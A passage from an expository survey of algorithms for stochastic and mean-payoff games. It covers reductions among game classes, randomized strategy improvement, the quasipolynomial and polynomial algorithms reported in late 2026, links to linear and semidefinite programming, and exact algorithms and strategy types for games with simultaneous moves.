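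With 100 states and numbers up to 50, some of the rewards are $10^{100}$. Such a reward takes only 333 binary digits to write down, but an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the largest reward would not finish in any practical amount of time. This is why the pseudopolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games did not settle the complexity of parity games.

The second arrow is the rounding argument of Zwick and Paterson, whose discount factor also has a short description. The third leads to simple stochastic games, which Condon introduced. In these games some states toss a coin, and Max tries to maximise the probability of reaching a target state. To turn a discounted game into one, rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. At every stage, let play end with probability $1-\beta$, and in that case let Max win with probability equal to the reward. Max's probability of winning is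 then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\beta)\,\beta^{\,n-1}\,\mathbb{E}[r_n],$$

which is exactly the discounted payoff. In the running example, dividing the rewards by 8 makes "go" an immediate win with probability $1-\beta$ and a move to state 2 otherwise. At $\beta=0.9$, Max wins from state 1 with probability $53/116$, or about 0.46.

Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) point out in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that a simple stochastic game is a stochastic mean-payoff game with reward 1 at every stage in the target state and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 1 if play reaches the target and 0 if it does not. In the other direction, a stochastic mean-payoff game can be reduced to a discounted game with $\beta$ close enough to 1, and then to a simple stochastic game. Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that, when rewards and probabilities are written in binary, a solver for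 either problem can be used to solve the other with polynomially many calls.

This equivalence explains why random moves are an obstacle to value iteration. Condon's games contain no large numbers, since the coins are fair and the only rewards are 0 and 1. A pseudopolynomial algorithm for them would therefore be polynomial, and it would solve all the games in the chain. Value iteration is not pseudopolynomial for these games, because a row of coin tosses can make play exponentially slow.

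The chain also connects the games to problems outside game theory. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) lists several that are equivalent to deterministic mean-payoff games. One is deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution when maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. Parity games are equivalent to model checking for the modal μ-calculus, a logic for stating what hardware or software should do.

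### Subexponential algorithms and parity games

Before 2026, the best general bounds came from randomized strategy improvement. Ludwig described such an algorithm for simple stochastic games in 1995. Suppose Max has two actions in each of $n$ states and starts from some strategy.

1. Pick one of Max's states at random, and keep its current action.
2. Find the best strategy with that action, by applying the same algorithm to the other $n-1$ states.
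3. If switching the action in the picked state would now be an improvement, switch it and start again from the new strategy. Otherwise stop.

To see why the random choice helps, consider the best that Max can guarantee while keeping the original action in a given state, and rank the states by this guarantee, lowest first. If the picked state has rank $k$ and Max then switches, the new strategy is better than anything possible with the original action in any of the $k$ lowest-ranked states. Those $k$ actions never return, so at most $n-k$ states remain undecided. Since $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n$, the expected number of switches $T(n)$ satisfies

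$$T(n)\ \le\ T(n-1)+1+\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}T(i),\qquad T(0)=0.$$

The bound grows roughly like $e^{2\sqrt n}$. For 100 states it is about 28 million switches, whereas Max has about $10^{30}$ strategies. Björklund and Vorobyov extended the approach to other games in the chain, as did Halman. In July 2026 the fastest known randomised algorithm was still of this type. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* covers games with and without random moves.

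Parity games moved ahead of the others in 2017. Calude, Jain and colleagues, in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, solved a game with $n$ states and $m$ different numbers in time

$$O\!\left(n^{\log m+6}\right),$$

where the best earlier bound had been $n^{O(\sqrt n)}$. For a fixed $m$, their other algorithm takes time proportional to $n^5$, plus a term that depends only on $m$.

Some ideas from parity games also work for mean-payoff games, and Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and Mogavero (2024) built an algorithm from two of them in *Solving mean-payoff games via quasi dominions*. But later work indicated that the known quasipolynomial methods for parity games do not extend to mean-payoff games, which had no comparable bound for nine years.

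### The quasipolynomial algorithms of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, called it more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades combined, if the proofs hold up. The *OpenAI Math Collection* has one family of papers on mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Soleymani and Farina, it contains quasipolynomial algorithms for three kinds of game:

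- deterministic mean-payoff games, in a manuscript dated September 25;
- stochastic mean-payoff games, in a manuscript dated October 5;
- mean-payoff parity games, which combine an average payoff with a parity condition.

There is also a separate randomised algorithm for the deterministic case.

The algorithm for stochastic games covers every finite perfect-information game with integer rewards and rational probabilities. As Lu and colleagues describe it, it uses no randomness and finds all states with a value of at least 0. Subtracting $c$ from every reward turns this into a test for any other threshold. If $L$ is the length of the whole input, the running time is

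$$2^{O\left((\log(L+2))^2\right)}$$

bit operations. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^{\sqrt L}$ once $L$ is large. For moderate sizes the comparison can go the other way. Ignoring the constants, $2^{\sqrt n}$ and $2^{(\log n)^2}$ are equal at $n=65{,}536$, and for a game with 1,000 states the quasipolynomial expression is the larger one by a factor of about $10^{20}$.

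The algorithms use the monotonicity of the value operator, the right-hand side of Shapley's equation, meaning that raising the values of the next states never lowers the value of the current state.

OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, for only some of the families in the release. Soleymani and Farina found a different quasipolynomial algorithm in the same month, so the existence of such an algorithm does not depend on OpenAI's proofs.

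Their algorithm does not need monotonicity. It finds the fixed point of any map $f$ on a $d$-dimensional cube that satisfies

$$\max_i|f_i(x)-f_i(y)|\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\max_i|x_i-y_i| .$$

For a discounted game, $f$ is the right-hand side of Shapley's equation, $d$ is the number of states and $\gamma=1-\beta$. Repeated substitution takes on the order of $1/\gamma$ steps, which is exponential in the number of digits of $\gamma$. A faster algorithm has to choose its trial points in some way other than applying $f$ to the previous one.

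Evaluating $f$ at a trial point $x$ gives partial information about where the fixed point $v$ lies. Let $i$ be the coordinate in which $x$ and $v$ are furthest apart. Since $f_i(x)$ is closer to $v_i$ than $x_i$ is, the step from $x_i$ to $f_i(x)$ goes in the right direction. In the other coordinates, the step may go in the wrong direction. The running example with $\beta=0.9$ has $v=(3.66,\,3.17)$. At the trial point $x=(0,3)$, the right-hand side of Shapley's equation is $(3.5,\,0)$, so the step goes up in state 1, which is correct, and down in state 2, which is wrong. Because $i$ depends on the unknown $v$, the evaluation does not show which coordinate's direction is reliable.

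Soleymani and Farina's algorithm maintains a cube that contains $v$. In each round, for every coordinate $i$, it moves one of the two opposite faces inwards by $D/8$, where $D$ is the cube's side length. At least one of the two faces can always move without excluding $v$, and either can if $v_i$ is not within $D/8$ of a face. In the running example, the first cube can be $[0,8]^2$, where any face can move in by 1. In general, the algorithm has to identify the coordinates where $v_i$ is close to a face.

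It first does this very inaccurately. It splits the coordinates of a box into a narrow half and a wide half, solves a smaller fixed-point problem for each half, and combines the answers. This detects only the coordinates where $v_i$ is extremely close to a face. The algorithm then repeats the test on several boxes and takes a majority vote, a technique from machine learning called boosting, which makes the detection accurate enough. To find a point within $\varepsilon$ of $v$, the whole procedure takes at most

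$$\left(\log\frac1{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2 d}$$

operations and evaluations of $f$, for some constant $C$. With polynomially many digits of accuracy, this is about $2^{O(\log^3 d)}$. Simple stochastic games can then be solved exactly, and the equivalence of Andersson and Miltersen extends the result to stochastic mean-payoff games. The best earlier bound for such maps had about $\sqrt d$ in the exponent instead of $\log^2 d$.

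### The polynomial algorithms of November 2026

On November 24, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Four days later, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) listed a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in perfect-information stochastic games among the month's results on linear programming.

Lu and colleagues adapt a search procedure from OpenAI's paper to find approximate fixed points in time polynomial in the dimension and in the number of digits of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. In October, Soleymani and Farina had called the existence of such an algorithm a central open problem and pointed out that it would give polynomial-time algorithms for simple stochastic games and stochastic mean-payoff games.

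The procedure handles wrong hints with a betting scheme. It uses a large pool of "experts", each a simple rule with guessed bounds on up to four coordinates of the fixed point. All experts start with equal wealth, and each gains or loses some after every hint. The procedure chooses trial points so that the total wealth never increases. If the final answer were wrong, the experts with correct guesses would hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The pool is too large to store each expert separately, so the procedure groups experts that behave alike.

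The algorithm is polynomial but impractical, because the number of trial points grows like $d^{60}$, with enormous constants. With the values that Lu and colleagues use, a problem with two coordinates needs more than $10^{40}$ trial points. The running example is such a problem, and strategy improvement solved it in two rounds.

### Running times that do not depend on the numbers

For deterministic mean-payoff games, Lu and colleagues prove more. Their algorithm is strongly polynomial. With $k$ random states, and $N$ for the number of states and moves plus 2, it takes

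$$N^{O(2^k)}$$

operations, whatever the rewards and probabilities are. It returns the exact value of every state and a pair of pure stationary strategies that is optimal from all of them.

The deterministic part is a form of strategy improvement that updates both players' strategies at once. In a discounted game, the value lies between $L$ and $U$, the payoffs that the current strategies of Max and Min guarantee, respectively. The algorithm uses the midpoint of $L$ and $U$ to set up a new fixed-point problem whose unknowns have absolute value at most a quarter of the largest gap between $L$ and $U$. The solution shows where each player should switch, and these switches at least halve the largest gap.

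Halving alone would not give a bound independent of the rewards, because a gap of $10^{100}$ would take over 300 rounds to fall below 1. But the gap is always a combination, with small whole-number coefficients, of a fixed list of numbers that depend on the rewards and $\beta$. Suppose the list consists of 1 and $10^{100}$, and the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most 4. Every combination is then either at most 4 or at least $10^{100}-3$ in absolute value, so once the gap falls below $10^{100}-3$, it is at most 4. In general, the possible gaps lie in polynomially many narrow ranges, and repeated halving takes the gap through each range in polynomially many rounds.

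To handle random moves, the algorithm replaces one random state at a time with an absorbing state of unknown payoff $x$. It defines $g(x)$ as the expected value after the original random move, minus $x$. This function is strictly decreasing, and its zero is the state's true value.

As an example, let a fair coin lead either to a payoff of 1 for ever or to a state where Max can take 0.4 for ever or toss the coin again. Leaving discounting aside,

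$$g(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\max\{0.4,\,x\}-x .$$

The algorithm solves the simplified game treating $x$ as an unknown. At some point it must determine whether $x$ is greater than 0.4, so it computes $g(0.4)=0.3$. This is positive, so the true $x$ must be greater than 0.4. Max should therefore toss again, and the equation $x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x$ gives $x=1$.

Each such comparison can require solving the simplified game again. Removing a random state therefore roughly squares the running time, which is why the exponent contains $2^k$. The bound is strongly polynomial for any fixed number of random states, but not if that number grows with the game. The fixed-point search works for any number of random states, but its running time depends on the number of digits.

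For simple stochastic games with $k$ fair coin-toss states, much better bounds in terms of $k$ were already known. Lu and colleagues cite one by Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen of order $k2^k(k\log k+n)$.

The new solver's operation count has the same bound for every discount factor $\beta$ below 1, unlike that of Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick. The solver can therefore handle the average payoff by solving a single discounted game with a suitable $\beta$, even though this $\beta$ can be exponentially close to 1 with only one player and one random state.

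### Linear programming and the simplex method

OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm applies directly to MDPs, which can be written as linear programs, but a single linear program of the same form cannot solve a two-player game.

Allamigeon, Benchimol, Gaubert and Joswig had found a less direct link in 2014. They studied versions of the simplex method that choose each step using only combinatorial information, such as the signs of certain determinants, and proved that if any such version is strongly polynomial, deterministic mean-payoff games can also be solved in strongly polynomial time.

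The November results rule out that approach. The textbook simplex method follows the edges of a polyhedron, so it needs at least as many steps as the shortest path between the corners where it starts and ends. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a path of polynomial length always exists, and OpenAI disproved it with a proof checked in Lean. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial simplex method that visits only exact corners. The new algorithm for linear programming therefore cannot have the form that the 2014 theorem requires. It led to a polynomial algorithm for games because its search procedure also works for fixed points.

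The disproof is not evidence against strategy improvement, because in an MDP with $n$ states, changing one state's action at a time leads from any pure stationary strategy to any other in at most $n$ changes. The exponential examples for strategy improvement come from switching rules that take unnecessarily long routes. Huiberts also notes that practical simplex programs do not follow edges so strictly, and that versions which slightly perturb the constraints run in polynomial time.

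### Semidefinite programming

A semidefinite program is the problem of finding a symmetric matrix that satisfies given linear equations and has no negative eigenvalues. In *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024) show how to turn a system of inequalities built from maxima, averages and added constants into such a program in polynomial time. Simple stochastic games and stochastic mean-payoff games can be written as systems of this kind.

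A change of scale makes the connection plausible. Represent a number $x$ by $X=B^x$ for a very large base $B$, and do the same for $y$ and $z$. Then

$$x\le\tfrac12(y+z)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \begin{pmatrix}Y&X\\X&Z\end{pmatrix}\ \text{has no negative eigenvalues},$$

because both conditions say that $X^2\le YZ$. So a fair coin toss becomes a condition on a $2\times2$ matrix. A choice by Max becomes the linear inequality $X\le Y+Z$, which implies that $x$ exceeds the larger of $y$ and $z$ by at most $\log_B 2$. For a large base this error is negligible.

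The reduction goes only from games to semidefinite programs, so a polynomial algorithm for semidefinite feasibility would also solve stochastic games. Before November 2026, this suggested that such an algorithm would be difficult to find. Stochastic games now have a polynomial algorithm, so the reduction is no longer evidence that semidefinite feasibility is hard.

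## Games whose good strategies need randomisation or memory

When a game fails every test for pure stationary strategies, the next step is to check who controls the transitions. If a single player controls them in each state, linear programming gives the exact value and optimal stationary strategies, though these may be mixed. If both players' actions affect the next state, the value may be irrational, every known exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and near-optimal play may need memory.

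### One controller: a pair of linear programs

Suppose that Min controls the transitions. If Max commits to a stationary strategy $f$, Min faces an MDP, which a linear program solves. Max's probabilities $f(a\mid s)$ affect only the rewards in that program, so it stays linear if we treat them as variables too. Max's program is to maximise $\sum_s v(s)$ subject to

$$v(s)\le\sum_t p(t\mid s,b)\,v(t),$$
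$$v(s)+h(s)\le\sum_a f(a\mid s)\,r(s,a,b)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,b)\,h(t)$$

for all $s$ and $b$, with $f(a\mid s)\ge0$ and $\sum_a f(a\mid s)=1$. If Max's actions affected the transitions, the second constraint would contain products of $f$ and $h$.

The dual program gives Min's strategy. Its variables are $\mu(s,b)\ge0$, $\nu(s,b)\ge0$ and $w(s)$, and it minimises $\sum_s w(s)$ subject to

$$w(s)\ge\sum_b\mu(s,b)\,r(s,a,b)\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$
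$$\sum_b\mu(t,b)=\sum_{s,b}p(t\mid s,b)\,\mu(s,b)\quad\text{for all }t,$$
$$\sum_b\big(\mu(t,b)+\nu(t,b)\big)=1+\sum_{s,b}p(t\mid s,b)\,\nu(s,b)\quad\text{for all }t.$$

If one copy of the game starts in each state, then $\mu(s,b)$ is the long-run fraction of time that Min chooses $b$ in $s$, summed over the copies, and $\nu$ describes how the copies reach the states where they settle. In each state $s$, Min should choose $b$ with probability proportional to $\mu(s,b)$, or to $\nu(s,b)$ if $\mu(s,b)$ is 0 for every $b$. *Two-person zero-sum stochastic games* (1991) shows that such a pair of programs gives the value and optimal stationary strategies for both players, and adds a decomposition method for multichain games.

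In a numerical version of Vrieze's inspector game, the smuggler (Max) sends a shipment to site A, where it is worth 60, or to site B, where it is worth 30. The inspector (Min) simultaneously chooses a site to inspect, and a shipment to that site earns nothing. The inspector loses 9 for changing sites, which the smuggler gains because the game is zero-sum. The state is the inspector's last site.

| Last site | Shipment to | Inspector picks A | Inspector picks B |
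|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 69 |
| A | B | 30 | 9 |
| B | A | 9 | 60 |
| B | B | 39 | 0 |

The inspector can reach either site from the other, so the value is a common number $c$. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the smuggler's probabilities of shipping to A in the two states, and let $d=h(A)-h(B)$. Max's program is then to maximise $c$ subject to

$$c\le30-30x_A,\qquad c\le9+60x_A-d,$$
$$c\le39-30x_B+d,\qquad c\le60x_B .$$

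Adding these with weights 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9 leaves only constants on the right and gives $c\le24$. The solution $x_A=1/5$, $x_B=2/5$ and $d=-3$ attains this bound, so the value is 24.

The four multipliers are the long-run fractions of time that the inspector spends staying at A, moving from A to B, moving from B to A, and staying at B. The inspector therefore picks A with probability 2/3 from either site, which is also optimal when travel is free. Only the smuggler responds to the travel cost, by shipping to A less often when the inspector is already there.

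### Switching control: a sequence of such programs

In a switching-control game, let $S_1$ be the states where Max controls the transitions. Once Max has fixed a mixed action in each of these states, nothing else that Max does affects the next state. Min is then the only controller, and the linear programs apply. For a discounted game, this gives a form of strategy improvement:

1. Choose a mixed action for Max in each state of $S_1$.
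2. Keep these actions fixed and solve the resulting single-controller game. Call its value $v$.
3. In each state $s$ of $S_1$, solve the matrix game from Shapley's equation, using $v$ for the next state. If its value is $v(s)$ in every such state, stop.
4. Wherever it is larger, switch to an optimal mixed action of that matrix, and return to step 2.

By Filar's argument, the actions in step 4 can be chosen from a finite list. In every round, the value $v$ rises in at least one state and falls in none, so no choice of actions repeats and the method stops.

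For the average payoff, we can keep $\lambda=1-\beta$ as a variable, as in strategy improvement for perfect-information games. Max's final actions in $S_1$ are then optimal for every small $\lambda$, so fixing them does not lower the long-run value. Finally, we solve a pair of linear programs for the average payoff to find Max's actions in the remaining states. Exchanging the players' roles gives Min's strategy.

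Gain and bias are enough in simple cases, such as the running example in which Min guesses whether Max will stay or go. If Max starts with "go", Min guesses "go" and plays "back", so the gain and all the biases are 0. The matrix in state 1 then has the entries 0 and 4 for staying and 12 and 0 for going, and its optimal mixed action is to stay with probability 3/4. With this action fixed, Max earns 3 per visit to state 1 whatever Min guesses, and leaves with probability 1/4. Playing "back" now gives an average of 12/5 and "wait" gives 7/3, so Min waits. The bias of state 2 is $-8/3$ and the new matrix in state 1 has value 7/3. Staying with probability 3/4 is still optimal, so the method stops after two rounds.

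### A value that solves a cubic equation

If both players affect the transitions in the same state, the value may be irrational even when nothing in the game is random. Oliu-Barton (2023), in *Absorbing games with irrational values*, gives this example:

| | Min's action 1 | Min's action 2 | Min's action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Max's action 1** | 1 for ever | 1 for ever | 2 for ever |
| **Max's action 2** | 1 for ever | 2 for ever | 0, then play again |
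| **Max's action 3** | 2 for ever | 0, then play again | 1 for ever |

If Max plays the three actions with probabilities $x_1,x_2,x_3$ at every stage, the long-run payoffs against Min's three actions are

$$x_1+x_2+2x_3,\qquad\frac{x_1+2x_2}{x_1+x_2},\qquad\frac{2x_1+x_3}{x_1+x_3}.$$

The last two are ratios because a stage at which play continues has no effect on the long-run average. All three payoffs are equal at about $(0.325,\ 0.245,\ 0.430)$, and their common value is about 1.43. The table is symmetric, so Min can use the same probabilities to hold Max to this amount. The exact value is the only real root of

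$$z^3-5z^2+10z-7 .$$

### One matrix for the whole game

Shapley's equation links the values of all the states. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018) gives an equation for the value from one starting state that does not involve the values of the others.

Let $f$ and $g$ be pure stationary strategies with transition matrix $P$ and reward vector $r$. By Cramer's rule, their discounted payoff from state $s$ is a ratio of two determinants:

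$$\gamma_\lambda(f,g)(s)=\frac{D_s(f,g)}{D_0(f,g)},\qquad D_0(f,g)=\det\big(I-(1-\lambda)P\big),$$

where $D_s(f,g)$ is the same determinant with column $s$ replaced by $\lambda r$. For any number $z$, form a matrix with one row for each pure stationary strategy of Max and one column for each of Min's:

$$W_\lambda(z)[f,g]=D_s(f,g)-z\,D_0(f,g).$$

Attia and Oliu-Barton prove that $v_\lambda(s)$ is the only $z$ for which this matrix game has value 0.

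Multiplying out the ratio lets us average determinants instead of payoffs. Row $t$ of each determinant depends only on what the players do in state $t$. So if Max randomises independently in each state, the determinants for the mixed strategy are the corresponding averages of those for the pure ones, which is not true of the payoffs. Suppose Max uses an optimal stationary strategy of the discounted game and $z=v_\lambda(s)$. The payoff is at least $z$ against each $g$, so $D_s-zD_0\ge0$ in every column, and the value of the matrix game is at least 0. By the same argument for Min, it is at most 0. Since $D_0\ge\lambda^n$ in a game with $n$ states, raising $z$ lowers every entry, so the value is 0 for only one $z$.

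For the average payoff, let

$$F(z)=\lim_{\lambda\to0}\frac{\operatorname{Val}W_\lambda(z)}{\lambda^n},$$

where infinite limits are allowed. The long-run value is the point at which $F$ changes from positive to negative. In the Big Match, each of the two absorbing states multiplies the whole matrix by $\lambda$. Without these factors, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1-z&-z\\-\lambda z&\lambda(1-z)\end{pmatrix},$$

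with value $\lambda(1-2z)/(1+\lambda)$ for $z$ between 0 and 1. So $F(z)=1-2z$, which changes sign at 1/2. In the cubic example, $F$ jumps from $+\infty$ to $-\infty$ at the value. If we write $u$ for $1-z$, the cubic itself is the determinant of the limiting matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}u&u&u+1\\u&u+1&0\\u+1&0&u\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same determinants explain why that example needs three actions per player. Oliu-Barton proves that a game with one non-absorbing state, rational data and no random transitions has a rational value if either player has fewer than three actions. The equation for the value then involves a determinant of size at most $2\times2$, and either the $z^2$ terms cancel or the equation splits into linear factors with rational coefficients.

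### Exact algorithms and what they cost

The oldest general method tests lower bounds on the value with a general decision procedure for statements about real numbers. The value from $s$ is at least $c$ exactly when, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a $\lambda_0>0$ such that $v_\lambda(s)\ge c-\varepsilon$ for all $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_0$. The procedure can check this condition because the optimality conditions of the discounted game are polynomial inequalities. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger showed in 2008 that the check takes exponential time. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, add that the procedure needs only polynomial memory, because the number of alternations between "for every" and "there is" does not grow with the game. Binary search over $c$ then approximates the value.

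This method takes exponential time even for games with very few states. In *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (2012), Hansen, Koucký and colleagues give a recursive bisection method, first presented in 2011, that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of states. However, the degree of the polynomial is $O(n)^{n^2}$ for $n$ states. Ignoring the constant, that is $3^9=19{,}683$ for three states.

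Oliu-Barton (2018), in *New algorithms for solving stochastic games*, uses the matrix $W_\lambda(z)$ to do much better. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Fix a sufficiently small $\lambda$ and start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Let $z$ be the midpoint. Compute the entries of $W_\lambda(z)$, and find the value of this matrix game by linear programming.
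3. If the value is at least 0, keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise keep the lower half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the interval is short enough.

To recover the exact value, the algorithm passes this approximation to a method of Kannan, Lenstra and Lovász, which finds the polynomial that has the value as a root. The algorithm then returns that polynomial and an interval that contains the value but no other root. For the cubic example, it could return $z^3-5z^2+10z-7$ and the interval from 1 to 2.

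| Method | Result | Worst-case running time |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger | Comparison with a threshold | Exponential, even for a fixed number of states |
| Hansen, Koucký and colleagues | Exact value | Polynomial for a fixed number of states, but doubly exponential in that number |
| Oliu-Barton | Exact value | Polynomial in the number of pure stationary strategies |

With $n$ states and $p$ actions per player in each state, each player has $p^n$ pure stationary strategies. Ten states with two actions each give a matrix with about a million entries, which a computer can handle. Twenty such states give about a trillion entries, and each entry requires computing two determinants.

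The numbers in the matrix can also be very long. For an error of at most $2^{-r}$, Oliu-Barton proves that it is enough to take

$$\lambda=2^{-4nd(\operatorname{bit}(n)+\operatorname{bit}(d)+\operatorname{bit}(N))-rnd}.$$

Here $d$ is the smaller of the two players' numbers of pure stationary strategies, $N$ is a common denominator of the data and $\operatorname{bit}$ counts binary digits. For the Big Match and $r=10$, the formula gives $2^{-180}$, although every $\lambda$ gives exactly 1/2 in that game. In other games $\lambda$ does need exponentially many digits, since a result of Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen implies that about $p^{n/2}$ digits are not always enough. They also proved that value iteration and strategy iteration cannot run in polynomial time on these games.

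The value can also be a complicated number. It is a root of a polynomial of degree at most $d$, and some games reach this bound. For three states with two actions each, the bound is 8, compared with 729 for the earlier bound of Hansen, Koucký and colleagues.

### Short proofs of approximate values

In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee proved that an approximate value always has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Earlier methods also gave short proofs, but checking them required solving a further NP problem.

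One obstacle is that near-optimal stationary strategies may need probabilities as small as $2^{-2^n}$, which have exponentially many binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee express each number by adding and subtracting a few powers of 2, whose exponents they write in binary. For example, $1/2-2^{-2^{100}}$ then takes only about a hundred digits. A computer can quickly add, multiply and compare numbers in this form.

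The proof does not describe strategies for the endless game, since these may need unlimited memory. Instead it describes stationary strategies $f$ and $g$ for a discounted game with $\beta$ extremely close to 1, together with bounds $L$ and $U$ on what they guarantee. To check $L$, the computer tests whether

$$L(s)\le(1-\beta)\,r(s,f,b)+\beta\sum_t p(t\mid s,f,b)\,L(t)$$

for every state $s$ and every action $b$ of Min, where $r(s,f,b)$ and $p(t\mid s,f,b)$ are averages over Max's mixed action. If so, Max guarantees at least $L$. The test for $U$ reverses the inequality and the players' roles. When $L$ and $U$ are close together, they determine the value approximately.

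It is harder to show that short bounds exist. Asadi and Chatterjee apply one increasing, convex function $\varphi$ to all the exact values, with $\varphi(x)$ slightly below $x$. Because $\varphi$ is convex, an average of its values is at least its value at the average, so the inequalities still hold. They make $\varphi$ piecewise linear and choose the pieces so that its values at the relevant points have short descriptions. Rounding the exact values separately does not work, because with $\beta$ so close to 1 the inequalities leave almost no room for error.

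The result does not give a polynomial algorithm, and it leaves little evidence that approximation is hard. Asadi and Chatterjee list the lower bound that approximation is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, but a polynomial algorithm for those games appeared that same month. The fixed-point search behind that algorithm also works with simultaneous moves, since evaluating Shapley's equation once only requires solving a matrix game in each state. Approximation therefore takes polynomial time for a discounted game whose $\beta$ is written in binary. For the average payoff, the obstacle is again that $1-\beta$ may have exponentially many digits.

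Comparing the exact value with a threshold appears to be harder. No polynomial-time method is known for deciding whether a list of $k$ additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. Repeated squaring can give this number exponentially many digits. Asadi and Chatterjee turn any such list into a game whose value is above 1/2 exactly when the final number is positive. The game has states that negate, average and multiply values, and both players randomise in the multiplying states. It has no random transitions and only two actions per player.

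### What kind of strategy to look for

The algorithms above compute the value but do not give a strategy for the endless game. The first thing to find out is whether a stationary strategy will do, or at least a Markov strategy, which can also depend on the stage number. Flesch and colleagues show that, for either player,

$$\begin{matrix}\text{optimal}\\ \text{stationary}\end{matrix}\Rightarrow\begin{matrix}\text{optimal}\\ \text{Markov}\end{matrix}\Leftrightarrow\begin{matrix}\text{optimal}\\ \text{of any kind}\end{matrix}\Rightarrow\begin{matrix}\varepsilon\text{-optimal}\\ \text{stationary}\end{matrix}\Rightarrow\begin{matrix}\varepsilon\text{-optimal}\\ \text{Markov}\end{matrix}$$

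Each entry means that such a strategy exists, for every $\varepsilon>0$ where $\varepsilon$ appears. None of the one-way arrows can be reversed. The arrows imply that if no stationary strategy comes close to the value, no optimal strategy of any kind exists.

A player with an optimal strategy might still have no optimal stationary one, as this game shows:

| | Min picks left | Min picks right |
|---|---|---|
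| **Max plays safe** | 1, then play again | 0, then play again |
| **Max takes a risk** | 0, then play again | 1 for ever |

If Max takes the risk with probability $p>0$ at every stage, Min's best reply is to pick left, and Max gets $1-p$. If Max never takes the risk, Min picks right and Max gets 0. The value is therefore 1, but no stationary strategy guarantees it.

Max can play optimally in the long run with a Markov strategy, taking the risk with probability $1/\sqrt n$ at stage $n$. Over $N$ stages, Max loses at most $2\sqrt N$ in expectation at the stages where Min picks left. Each time Min picks right, the payoff becomes fixed at 1 with probability at least $1/\sqrt N$, so the expected loss at these stages is at most $\sqrt N$. The average is thus at least $1-3/\sqrt N$ against every strategy of Min. Flesch and colleagues use $1/n$ instead, which is also optimal in the long run. But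 if Min knows that the game will last $N$ stages, Min can hold the average against this second strategy to about 0.65 by picking left for the first half and right for the second.

In another game by Flesch and colleagues, Markov strategies come arbitrarily close to the value, while stationary strategies guarantee nothing:

| State | Max's action | Min picks left | Min picks right |
|---|---|---|---|
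| 1 | top | 1, stay in state 1 | 0, stay in state 1 |
| 1 | bottom | 1, go to state 2 | 1 for ever |
| 2 | top | 1, go to state 1 | 0, stay in state 2 |
| 2 | bottom | 0 for ever | 1 for ever |

If Max uses a stationary strategy, Min plays right in any state where Max always plays top, and left elsewhere. The reward is then 0 from some point on, either because play stays in one of the two states or because Max has played bottom in state 2.

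Suppose instead that Max plays bottom with probability about $1/(Kn)$ at stage $n$, for a large $K$. If Min always picks left, visits to state 2 become so rare that Max is unlikely ever to play bottom there. If Min picks right for a positive fraction of the time, the probabilities at those stages have an infinite sum, so Max eventually plays bottom at one of them and then receives 1 for ever. Max can therefore guarantee almost 1 by keeping track of the stage number.

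### Testing for optimal stationary strategies

Vrieze gives a system of equations that has a solution exactly when both players have optimal stationary strategies. The unknowns are $v$ and a separate bias for each player:

$$v(s)=\operatorname*{Val}_{A(s)\times B(s)}\Big[\sum_t p(t\mid s,a,b)\,v(t)\Big],$$
$$v(s)+h_1(s)=\operatorname*{Val}_{E_1(s)\times B(s)}\Big[r(s,a,b)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a,b)\,h_1(t)\Big],$$
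$$v(s)+h_2(s)=\operatorname*{Val}_{A(s)\times E_2(s)}\Big[r(s,a,b)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a,b)\,h_2(t)\Big].$$

Here $E_1(s)$ and $E_2(s)$ contain the corner points of the players' sets of optimal mixed actions in the first matrix. In every solution, $v$ is the value. Max plays optimally by using optimal actions of the second matrix in each state, and Min plays optimally by using optimal actions of the third matrix.

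In the Big Match, the value 1/2 makes "continue" Max's only optimal action in the first matrix. The second equation then says that

$$\tfrac12+h_1=\min\{0+h_1,\ 1+h_1\}=h_1,$$

which is impossible.

Stationary strategies may suffice from some starting states even if they fail from others. Vrieze proves that Min has $\varepsilon$-optimal stationary strategies from every state with the highest value, and that Max has an optimal stationary strategy from at least one of these states. The same is true for the states with the lowest value, with the roles exchanged. Max may not have an optimal stationary strategy from every state with the highest value. In the two-state game by Flesch and colleagues, states 1 and 2 and the absorbing state that pays 1 all have value 1, but Max can guarantee 1 with a stationary strategy only from the absorbing state.

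### How much memory is enough

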